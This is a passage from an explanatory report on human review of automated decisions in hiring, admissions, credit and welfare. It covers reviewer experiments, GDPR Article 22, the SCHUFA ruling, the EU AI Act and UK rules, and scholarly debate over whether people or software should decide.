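| The algorithm's top picks alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |
| of these, people contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| of these, people found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

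The algorithm alone would have fallen below the US four-fifths threshold. Recruiters who used it and then ran their own searches came closest to equal treatment, and Kaya and Bogers conclude that this combination is the fairest method.

The evidence for that ranking is weaker than the evidence that recruiters corrected the algorithm. Recruiters decided when to skip the list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked. If they skipped it more often for jobs that few women train for, their ratio would be lower even if they were equally biased. (The paper's text also gives the gap between recruiters with and without the list as 0.063, while the figures in the table differ by 0.041.) Comparing recruiters and the algorithm on the same vacancies avoids this problem. Where recruiters used the list, the algorithm's top picks had a ratio of 0.710, and the people the recruiters contacted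 had a ratio of 0.854.

Recruiters did not see names, photos or gender, which Jobindex hides from search results. The algorithm may have learned its bias from earlier years, when recruiters could see names and photos. The gender gap narrowed as recruiters looked more closely, but it did not close. Among recruiters working alone, the ratio was 0.687 for the CVs that appeared on their screens and 0.813 for the people they contacted. Women were over-represented in only 13 of 87 job categories.

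### Two scores for the same college applicant

Of the reviewers in these experiments, admissions officers at a highly selective American university seem to have been influenced least. Lee and colleagues built two models to predict admission, using the same method but different years of past data. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw.

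The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73%. For each of these applicants, officers saw either the higher or the lower score at random. They admitted about 4.4% of applicants when shown the higher score and 4.0% when shown the lower. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant, and it did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores increased.

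This is good evidence against a large effect, but admission was so rare that even a small effect could matter. The margin of error runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points, so a luckier score could have raised an applicant's chance from 4.0% to as much as about 5.1%, an increase of more than a quarter.

The experiment cannot show why the effect was small. Officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have used them but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. It also did not compare officers who saw a score with officers who saw none, so it does not measure the influence of having a score at all. If both models shared a bias, the experiment would not have detected it.

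### Why the results differ

| Study | Reviewers | What they could use besides the machine's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Online participants | Equally good résumés, for four minutes | Copied moderate bias almost exactly |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | The same few facts the generic AI had | Followed it weakly, but enough to reverse the gender gap |
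| Kaya and Bogers | Professional recruiters | Their own search of the CV database | Reduced the algorithm's bias |
| Lee and colleagues | Admissions officers | Whole applications, including letters the models lacked | No clear effect of which score they saw |

Expertise can't be the whole explanation, since radiologists and bankers were swayed too. Access to independent information probably matters more. Admissions officers could read recommendation letters that the models had never processed, and Jobindex's recruiters could find other candidates. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect also used their own judgement of each case. Research cited by Lee and colleagues found that the staff's decisions reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and White children were selected for investigation from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. By contrast,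 Michigan's fraud investigators, who were often wrong, may have had only the averaged wages that had misled the software.

The studies also differ in the time reviewers had and the form of the advice. The résumé screeners had four minutes and saw explicit recommendations, while the university described its score to officers as a rough guide to where to focus. These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a single cause. None of the four tested whether reviewers do better if they judge a case before seeing the machine's output.

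### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that review requirements can do harm. People often can't provide the oversight these policies require, but the requirement reassures officials and the public, so an agency can adopt a flawed system that it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. The reviewer is also easy to blame when something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame and protect the system, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

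Green wants to move the burden to institutions, so that before deployment an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human review works. The public would also have a say in whether to approve it. The EDPS likewise recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. Two of the résumé study's researchers argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that current rules requiring a human in the loop do not address the influence measured in the study, though they do not propose removing people from the process.

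The experiments support Green's premise that a reviewer's presence is not a safeguard in itself. They do not show that review always fails, but his proposal requires only evidence about the particular system. A more serious objection is that if only software must be shown to work, an agency may keep a worse manual process, as Amsterdam may have done. The existing process should therefore have to meet the same test.

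### What makes review work

The EDPS accepts that much human oversight is symbolic but thinks that organisations can design it better. Its 2025 paper adopts four conditions from earlier research:

- The reviewer has a practical way to intervene and override the system.
- The reviewer has the information needed to understand and evaluate the result.
- The reviewer has real authority to disagree.
- The reviewer intends to protect the people affected, and the organisation's targets don't push the other way.

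Poland's system for sorting unemployed people into three groups did not meet the third condition. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers could formally override a classification, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends giving reviewers training and enough time for each case, having outsiders audit the process regularly, and adding a second reviewer for important decisions. Evidence for these measures is mixed. In a flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training on automation bias made people less likely to follow bad instructions from the computer (commission errors), but no less likely to miss problems it had not flagged (omission errors). Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. This is evidence against having a second reviewer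 sit alongside the first, but the experiment didn't test having two reviewers judge separately and then compare answers.

Telling people they are accountable may not help much either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

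Explanations can make reviewers' decisions worse. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of a model. The clinicians chose worse treatments when the model was wrong and gave a simple, easily understood explanation. The professionals in Germany and Italy also saw how each characteristic had affected the AI's grade, and they earned no more than colleagues without AI.

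Two other measures look promising. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which at least leaves evidence of whether they formed one. They can also practise on planted errors. Airport security software inserts fake threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. A welfare agency could do the same with invented files, as long as no real claimant's payment depended on them.

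An audit of human review has to measure more than how often reviewers agree with the software. Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases, which could mean that the tool was good or that nobody was really checking it. Suppose an agency tests its software on 1,000 old files for which experts have established the right answer, and the software gets 100 wrong. Reviewers who see the software's results correct 30 of those errors but also overturn 20 correct results, which leaves 90 errors. If other caseworkers make only 80 errors on the same files without the software, the agency would do better without it. An audit that counted only the 50 overrides would have made the review look diligent. Breaking the errors down by group would also show whether reviewers follow the software more often for some groups than for others, which the totals can hide.

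## The European right not to be judged by a machine alone, and the SCHUFA ruling

In Europe, whether a decision is legal can depend on whether a human reviewer really weighed the case. EU data protection law generally bars companies and public agencies from making important decisions about people by software alone, so an organisation may avoid the ban by involving a person. In 2023 the EU's highest court made the ban harder to avoid in this way. The UK has since relaxed its own version of the ban.

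### From France's 1978 law to Article 22

The rule began in France. In 1974 the newspaper Le Monde revealed a government plan to link state files on the whole population through a single identity number, and the outcry led to the data protection act of January 1978. The act barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's conduct on an automated profile. Officials and companies could consider such a profile but could not base a decision on it alone. People also had the right to learn and dispute the reasoning behind an automated result used against them.

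The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required every member state to adopt a similar rule for decisions based solely on an automated evaluation of, for example, someone's creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them to a similarly significant degree. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

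Dana, the invented claimant whose housing benefit a program stopped, would have a clear case, because nobody opened her file. If a clerk had glanced at the result and approved it, the agency could say that the decision was not solely automated. The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in their 2018 guidelines. They wrote that a token gesture does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

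An organisation may still let software decide alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to justify a fully automated decision must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

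Under the 2018 guidelines, the contract exception can apply even to hiring, because an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. Such an employer could therefore reject people automatically, as long as it offered a human review on request.

Article 22 already applied in England when Ofqual's formula set the 2020 exam grades. Ofqual maintained that the model made no automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff took part, but none of them checked whether each student deserved the grade. The EDPS cites the episode as an example of oversight without authority, noting that Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

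If Ofqual had accepted that the grades were automated, UK law at the time would have let each student ask, within a month, for the decision to be reconsidered or for a new one that involved a person. With no exam scripts, the boards would have had to review teachers' evidence for each student. Ofqual would have needed a real appeal route before results day, or a different method.

### The SCHUFA case

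The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The Dutch court that struck down the SyRI law in 2020 had relied on the right to private life. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan.

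A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which put the question to the CJEU.

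The German judges had noticed a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation. The lender might owe her one but could not give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the judges closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. They tested it against the conditions in Article 22:

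1. **Is it a decision?** The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a person's creditworthiness as a probability.
2. **Is it solely automated?** SCHUFA's software produces the score by profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics.
3. **Does it have a significant effect?** The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

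Calculating a score is therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also held that Article 22 bans automated decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it, which settled an argument over whether the article merely lets people object to them.

Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023) explains that SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied, and that the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether one did. German law requires a scientifically recognised method and forbids scores based only on a person's address. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts that these rules were enough, because the statute regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU added that any national law authorising automated decisions must let people obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law must also require organisations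 to use sound statistical methods and guard against errors and discrimination.

One difficulty with the ruling is that a score's legal status depends on how the recipient uses it. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everyone below a cut-off, while staff at the other also look at payslips and sometimes lend anyway. On the court's reasoning, SCHUFA has made an automated decision for the first bank and perhaps not for the second. After the ruling, SCHUFA said its customers mostly regarded the score as important but not as the only deciding factor. The banks hold the records that would show whether this is true.

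In California, Workday argues, as SCHUFA did, that its customers make the decisions. Under the CJEU's reasoning, if recruiters almost never open the files of applicants labelled "low", the label could itself be the decision. An applicant in the EU could then ask whether and how software had scored her, whereas the American plaintiffs had to sue first.

A job applicant might have to ask the employer for an explanation, rather than the hiring vendor. SCHUFA scores people on its own account, whereas a hiring vendor usually processes applicants' data on an employer's behalf, and the GDPR puts most duties on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The employer would then have to get the explanation from its vendor.

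### What explanation the company owes

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that finding then asked the CJEU what the agency had to disclose.

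Lawyers had argued for years over whether the GDPR gives people a right to have an individual decision explained, because Article 22 does not mention one and the preamble, which does, is not binding. The CJEU found the right in Article 15, which gives people access to their own data. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggested telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

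A company can no longer refuse a person access to information just by claiming it is a trade secret. It must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The same rule would have helped disabled people in Idaho, where the state cut their care budgets using a formula it called a trade secret. The state could easily have shown them how each answer on the form affected their budget, and they could have checked that the assessor had recorded their answers correctly. But litigation revealed that the state had built the tool from a small fraction of its records, and an explanation of one person's result would not normally show that.

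### How the EU AI Act sorts uses

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. It also covers systems that help people make decisions, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system outside the Act.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices. Retorio, the video interview tool that gave higher marks to a candidate with a bookshelf in the background, would fall outside the ban but count as high-risk if it rated personality rather than emotion.

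High-risk uses are legal but come with duties. They include software that:

- decides who gets into a school or university, marks students' work or watches for cheating in exams
- filters job applications or evaluates candidates
- helps public agencies grant, reduce or reclaim benefits
- scores people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud

Under the Act, the developer must manage risks, use suitable and sufficiently representative training data, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act specifically requires that overseers be able to watch for automation bias. The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and tell those affected. Public bodies must also assess its impact on fundamental rights before they first use it.

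Other AI systems have few duties, though a chatbot must normally make clear that it is a machine.

Under the high-risk duties, Rotterdam could hardly have claimed that its welfare model's training data were representative, since they included so few young people. The city would also have had to look for bias before launch, but in practice nobody ran its bias-testing script. However, developers of benefits and hiring software normally certify their own compliance, so a careless developer could still approve a flawed model.

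The AI Act would not have covered Robodebt, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and the Australian program only divided, compared and subtracted. The older Article 22 has no such exclusion, so it would have been more useful to Priya, the invented warehouse worker who got a demand for money she didn't owe. Under Article 22, Australia would have needed legislation with safeguards before it could let the program raise debts on its own. Officials knew in 2015 that the plan needed legislation anyway and went ahead without it, so another legal requirement might not have stopped them, but it would have given a data protection regulator grounds to intervene.

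### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act's high-risk duties for hiring, education and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. Benefits software is also on the Act's high-risk list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national oversight. Companies can hardly show that they meet standards that don't exist yet, so some delay was reasonable. But the original Act largely exempts private companies' systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start gives vendors more time to sell exempt systems.

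The amendment also weakens a duty that matters for human review. Organisations no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough; they need only take measures to support that understanding.

The amendment also makes bias testing easier. Testing whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR protects as sensitive. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data to test for bias under strict conditions. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. Denmark's welfare agency, which said it held no demographic data on the people it scored, could use this permission to test its models, but the amendment doesn't oblige it to collect the data.

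Article 22 has not changed, but the European Commission proposed new wording in November 2025. The article would list when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to face them. A company could also use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Arendt, presents the new wording as a clarification. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

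EDRi's argument is stronger. A bank that could afford loan officers currently struggles to show that automation is necessary for the contract, but under the new wording it would no longer have to show that people couldn't do the work.

The proposed change to Article 22 may not survive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among member governments appeared to drop it. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes their decisions on personal data, AI training and cookies, but mentions no change to Article 22. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and final negotiations can begin only then.

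| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR | In force, with the Commission's rewording still under negotiation |
| AI Act ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* |
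| AI Act duties for high-risk uses in education, hiring, benefits and credit | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Relaxed since February 2026 |

### The UK's more permissive rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Decisions based on sensitive data still face tight limits, so a formula like the one in Arkansas, which set home-care hours from medical information, would remain restricted.

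The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision can count as solely automated even if a person took part. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

Michigan's fraud software, MiDAS, shows the difference between the two approaches. It worked mostly from wage records, which are not sensitive data, so the new UK rule could allow a similar system if the agency offered the required safeguards. But the people MiDAS accused often did not see the questionnaire, and a right to contest the decision would have done little for those who had not heard of it.

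Under the EU rule, Michigan would have needed a statute that authorised software to make fraud findings and required measures to minimise errors. The legislature might have passed one, and a badly drafted statute would have changed nothing. But serious testing would have exposed the software's errors before the state used it to accuse anyone.

The case for the UK's approach is that it gives organisations less reason to disguise automated decisions as human ones. An employer that wants to automate despite a ban is tempted to have someone click "approve" and call the process human. The UK rule lets the employer admit that software decides and provide the safeguards, which helps applicants more than a reviewer who never reads their files.

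Evidence from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests that some employers do neither. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, part of its report on automated recruitment, describes an employer that screens candidates with an online chat. The software scores their answers and gives each candidate a personality profile and a green, amber or red rating. A red rating does not formally rule anyone out, but the ICO saw no evidence that the employer regularly checked all the ratings for accuracy or bias. The employer also did not track how often reviewers offered jobs to candidates rated red.

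That missing number would help show how much the reviewers rely on the rating. Suppose 400 of 1,000 candidates get a red rating. If recruiters interview 40 of them, they evidently consider other things. If they interview one, a red rating in practice ends the application, much as a low SCHUFA score usually ended a loan application. The low figure alone wouldn't prove that recruiters defer to the rating, because recruiters who read every file might agree with a good tool. The employer could find out by having recruiters judge a sample of red-rated candidates without seeing the ratings.

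The ICO found that problems with human involvement, transparency and safeguards all suggested a lack of fairness. It says that employers who lack both meaningful human involvement and the safeguards are breaking the law. It also found good practice among many employers, who had asked vendors about bias tests, run their own trials or monitored results, some with monthly bias reviews. The tools often included optional questions about candidates' backgrounds, and employers used the answers to check for discrimination, not to choose whom to hire.

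Civil society groups and trade unions told the ICO that employers should routinely monitor and report aggregated data instead of focusing on whether individuals were treated fairly. Aggregated data would reveal a tool that marks down one group, but a candidate rated red by mistake would still need someone to read her answers. The ICO expects employers to let candidates contest a decision in good time, and an employer that fills the job before hearing the complaint does not meet that expectation.

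## Arguments over which decisions a person must make

European law starts from the view that software alone should not make important decisions about people. Several American scholars disagree, because the officials and recruiters who would decide instead also make many mistakes. Their opponents mostly accept that people often decide badly, but argue that software creates problems that greater accuracy would not solve.

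### The case for letting software decide

Discrimination by people is hard to prove, because people lie about their reasons or do not know them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that discrimination by software should be easier to prove. An investigator can rerun a program with one fact about a person changed, as reporters did with Rotterdam's welfare model, but can't do this with a recruiter's decision. She can also check records of which outcome the developers told the model to predict and which data they gave it. From these she can work out whether a gap in hiring rates comes from the choice of outcome, from the data, or from differences that existed before anyone applied, such as unequal schooling.

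Software can sometimes correct human bias too. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, a model can learn that these students do better at college than their letters suggest and raise its predictions for them, but it needs data on applicants' race to do this.

All of this depends on access to the models and their data. Kleinberg and colleagues want developers to store a model's training data and every other component for later examination. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. The plaintiffs suing Workday face roughly this difficulty.

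The best-known evidence on accuracy comes from bail decisions in New York. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, using an algorithm to identify the highest-risk defendants could in principle let judges jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who make up nine of every ten jail inmates, would benefit most.

That figure comes from a simulation in which the algorithm decides. The gains have been much smaller where judges received scores as advice. Lee and colleagues cite a study of Virginia, where judges' sentences moved with the scores but public safety did not improve as planners had expected. In a randomised trial of a different tool, the scores had little effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did next. Virginia's judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores. This may have wasted good predictions, but a judge can reasonably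 think that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still deserves a shorter sentence.

Narayanan objects that the New York result leaves open how dangerous a person must be before the state may jail them. He cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so harmful that, according to the researchers, no existing tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention.

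Human discretion has a poor record. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reports that differences between judges grew sharply after the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, almost doubling in some places. Some studies found that racial gaps widened as well. He also cites research in which probation officers who overrode a risk tool made its predictions less accurate.

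Software can also help people decide. *Better Together* (2025) describes two field experiments on a recruitment platform in which some recruiters saw reports from AI interviews and others saw only résumés. Candidates shortlisted with the reports passed a final human interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often. The margins of error are wide enough that the true gain could be close to zero. Of the applicants invited to an AI interview, 75% did not complete it.

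### Seven flaws in predicting people's futures

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy and biased, but they reject predictive optimization, a popular replacement for it. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS is an example. The definition excludes programs that apply written rules, such as Robodebt, and essay-marking software that imitates human marks.

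They illustrate the problem with an imaginary American state that scraps its minimum driving age and licenses teenagers whom a model rates as safe. The model works at first. Then families move to neighbourhoods that improve their children's scores, teenagers who get licences drive more recklessly because they believe they are safe, and those who are refused cannot find out why.

The table lists the seven flaws they identify, with examples from their paper and project website. The judgement about better models in the last column is not theirs.

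| Flaw | Example | Would a more accurate model help? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student who will drop out because she is moving to another city gains little from extra support | No. The college needs to know whom the support helps |
| The model predicts something other than the real goal | A tool meant to find the sickest patients predicted healthcare costs, which also depend on access to care | No. It would predict the wrong thing better |
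| The people differ from those in the training data | In some areas that use one bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so judges detain too many people | Only if it is accurate for local people |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS had 137 inputs but did about as well as a formula with two | Yes, up to a point. Some crimes happen on impulse |
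| Error rates differ between groups | COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants | Partly. The gaps can shrink |
| People cannot contest the result properly | None of the eight tools that the researchers studied closely offered a satisfactory way | Partly. Fewer people would need to |
| People change their behaviour to suit the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys gave patients less reason to look after their own | No, unless the measure is hard to manipulate |

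The researchers found 47 uses of predictive optimization in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight important ones to study. They found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every tool. However, they did not choose the eight at random, and "partial" evidence includes evidence about similar tools and the researchers' own analysis. The results show that the flaws are common, but there may be exceptions.

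Wang and colleagues also allow for exceptions. They call predictive optimization presumptively illegitimate, meaning that developers must show how a tool avoids the flaws before anyone uses it, and they offer 27 questions for developers to answer. At present, campaigners usually have to show that a tool does harm.

People who make predictions share several flaws with predictive software. A recruiter may have no clear idea of what she is trying to predict, and rejected applicants can rarely contest her choice. A presumption that applies only to software could therefore protect a worse human process. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing some predictions with a partial lottery, in which an employer or university picks at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard. That makes sense when nobody can tell which qualified candidate will do best, but, as they say, it suits bail much less well.

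The first flaw, the gap between predicting an outcome and choosing an action that improves it, may be the easiest to fix. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) brings together research on this gap. A college that wants to reduce drop-outs could offer tutoring to a random selection of its struggling students, measure who benefits, and aim later offers at similar students, though this takes longer than buying a prediction tool.

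### Due process, reasons and blame

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) objects to automation even when it involves no prediction, because programmers alter rules when they turn them into code, and the public, elected officials and courts cannot review the changes. Notices tell people too little to prepare a defence, and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. Arkansas later had most of these problems when a vendor miscoded cerebral palsy and nearly everyone who appealed lost.

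Citron also criticises the due process test that the Idaho judge applied, because it weighs costs one case at a time. Suppose an expert would charge $200,000 to work out what a benefits program does, and a claimant has lost $5,000. A court that looks only at her case will find the expert too expensive. But if the same fault has cost 1,000 people $5,000 each, the total loss is $5 million and the expert is worth the fee. Citron therefore wants officials to check the systems, because individual claimants can't be expected to do so one hearing at a time. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) calls for regulators to test scoring systems and for people to have a meaningful chance to challenge their scores.

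Better software would reduce mistakes but would not answer every objection to automated decisions. Robodebt's program calculated correctly, but its method was unlawful. Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that agencies have power because people trust their expertise. The Arkansas officials could not explain their own formula, so they had no expertise to offer, and a more accurate formula that they also couldn't explain would not have given them any.

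Supporters of the accountability argument go further and want a person who can give reasons, change the result and take the blame if it is wrong. Companies often separate these roles. Narayanan describes vendors who promise full automation when they sell a tool, then, once errors appear, point to small print requiring a person to make every final decision. The caseworker then takes the blame, as Ben Green warned.

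A human decision-maker without discretion is no better than an automated one. Narayanan gives the example of Viana Ferguson, a Facebook moderator who saw a picture of a White family with a Black child under the caption "a home is not a home without a pet." She could not persuade her manager to remove it, apparently because no rule covered an insult that came from the combination of picture and caption. The Dutch officials who reclaimed childcare benefit in full were also following a rule. The accountability argument therefore supports giving someone the power to make exceptions, which a human signature alone does not do.

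Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that some of these decisions are beyond algorithms, because they involve emotional and moral considerations and because automation pushes out whatever is hard to quantify. Language models weaken the second argument, since they can process a claimant's letter as well as her income. They don't settle the first, because a model that weighs hardship sensibly still cannot be held responsible for the result.

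Huq replies that governments often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, refuses most appeals without explanation. He adds that software has reasons behind it, which its designers supplied in advance when they chose its goal and data. This is a fair answer to the claim that automated decisions are arbitrary by nature, but it does not help Dana, the invented claimant who had left her job. Although the agency had a good reason to compare incomes, she needs someone to accept that its record about her is out of date.

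### Huq's right to a better machine

Huq knows this objection and discusses a real case like Dana's. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for federal housing assistance, and the mistake was discovered only when an official took the trouble to look into it. Huq still rejects a general right to a human decision.

His main reason is that a reviewer can add errors as well as remove them. People with money and education are more likely to appeal, whether or not they have a good case. His example, in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, is wealthy parents who persuade a teacher to raise grades that were correctly low.

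A hypothetical agency refuses 1,000 claims. It receives appeals from half of the people it wrongly refused and a tenth of those it rightly refused. The reviewer decides 80% of the appeals correctly.

| | Weaker software | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 10 |
| Appeals from people wrongly refused | 50 | 5 |
| Appeals from people rightly refused | 90 | 99 |
| Wrong refusals put right | 40 | 4 |
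| Correct refusals overturned | 18 | about 20 |
| Errors after appeals | 100 − 40 + 18 = 78 | 10 − 4 + 20 = 26 |

Appeals reduce errors with the weaker software but more than double them with the better software. Huq's argument therefore gets stronger as software improves, while most of the arguments against automation get weaker or stay the same.

But the total gives both kinds of error equal weight. With the better software, appeals correct four wrongful refusals but cause about 20 wrongful payments. They are still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than five times as much harm as a wrongful payment, which is probably true for a family that would lose its home. Huq would answer that the money could have gone to someone in need. The agency could also tell reviewers to overturn a refusal only on new evidence, such as a letter from Dana's former employer, which should prevent many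 of the 20 wrongful payments.

Huq's second reason is that many laws list the facts that count. Explaining that the road was empty doesn't help a driver who broke a numerical speed limit, and a sympathetic story may not help a benefit claimant either. But Dana qualifies under the agency's own rule, so she is not asking for an exception.

Huq's third reason is that if a tool keeps making a mistake, the agency should fix it for everyone. Robodebt supports this argument, because tribunal members rejected income averaging in case after case while the government went on using it. But someone has to notice the fault first. In Arkansas, a lawsuit by a few recipients exposed coding errors that affected hundreds, and in Massachusetts, a teacher spotted the wrong essay scores. Huq allows that individual reviews might be a way to find such problems.

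He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. The term covers more than statistical calibration. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the common standards of its industry. He leaves the details to later work. The second condition looks too weak for hiring software, because a tool could meet the industry's standards and still be useless at predicting job performance.

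### Do people want fair procedure for its own sake?

One objection to Huq doesn't depend on error rates. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that vulnerable people should not have to trade away basic rights, even if a calculation shows they would be better off. A survey can't prove this moral claim, but it can show whether people value procedure only because it corrects mistakes.

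Chuyao Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, recruited 1,919 American job seekers. (Angelina Wang, a different researcher, co-wrote the paper on predictive optimization.) Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather face. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and which safeguards it had.

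| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human looks again after a rejection, on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
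| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Applicants valued an appeal about as much in a system that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people as in one that wrongly rejects 30%, which suggests they did not value it only for correcting mistakes. Their preference for human involvement did not grow with the error rate either, measuring 28.5 points at 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%.

The researchers conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, but other explanations fit. Participants may have doubted that appeals work in a system that makes so many errors. They also may not have combined two facts about a system, though they clearly noticed the error rates. The choices were hypothetical, the appeals cost nothing, and no system had an error rate below 10%, so the experiment can't show whether people would still want the option to appeal decisions made by software that is almost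 never wrong.

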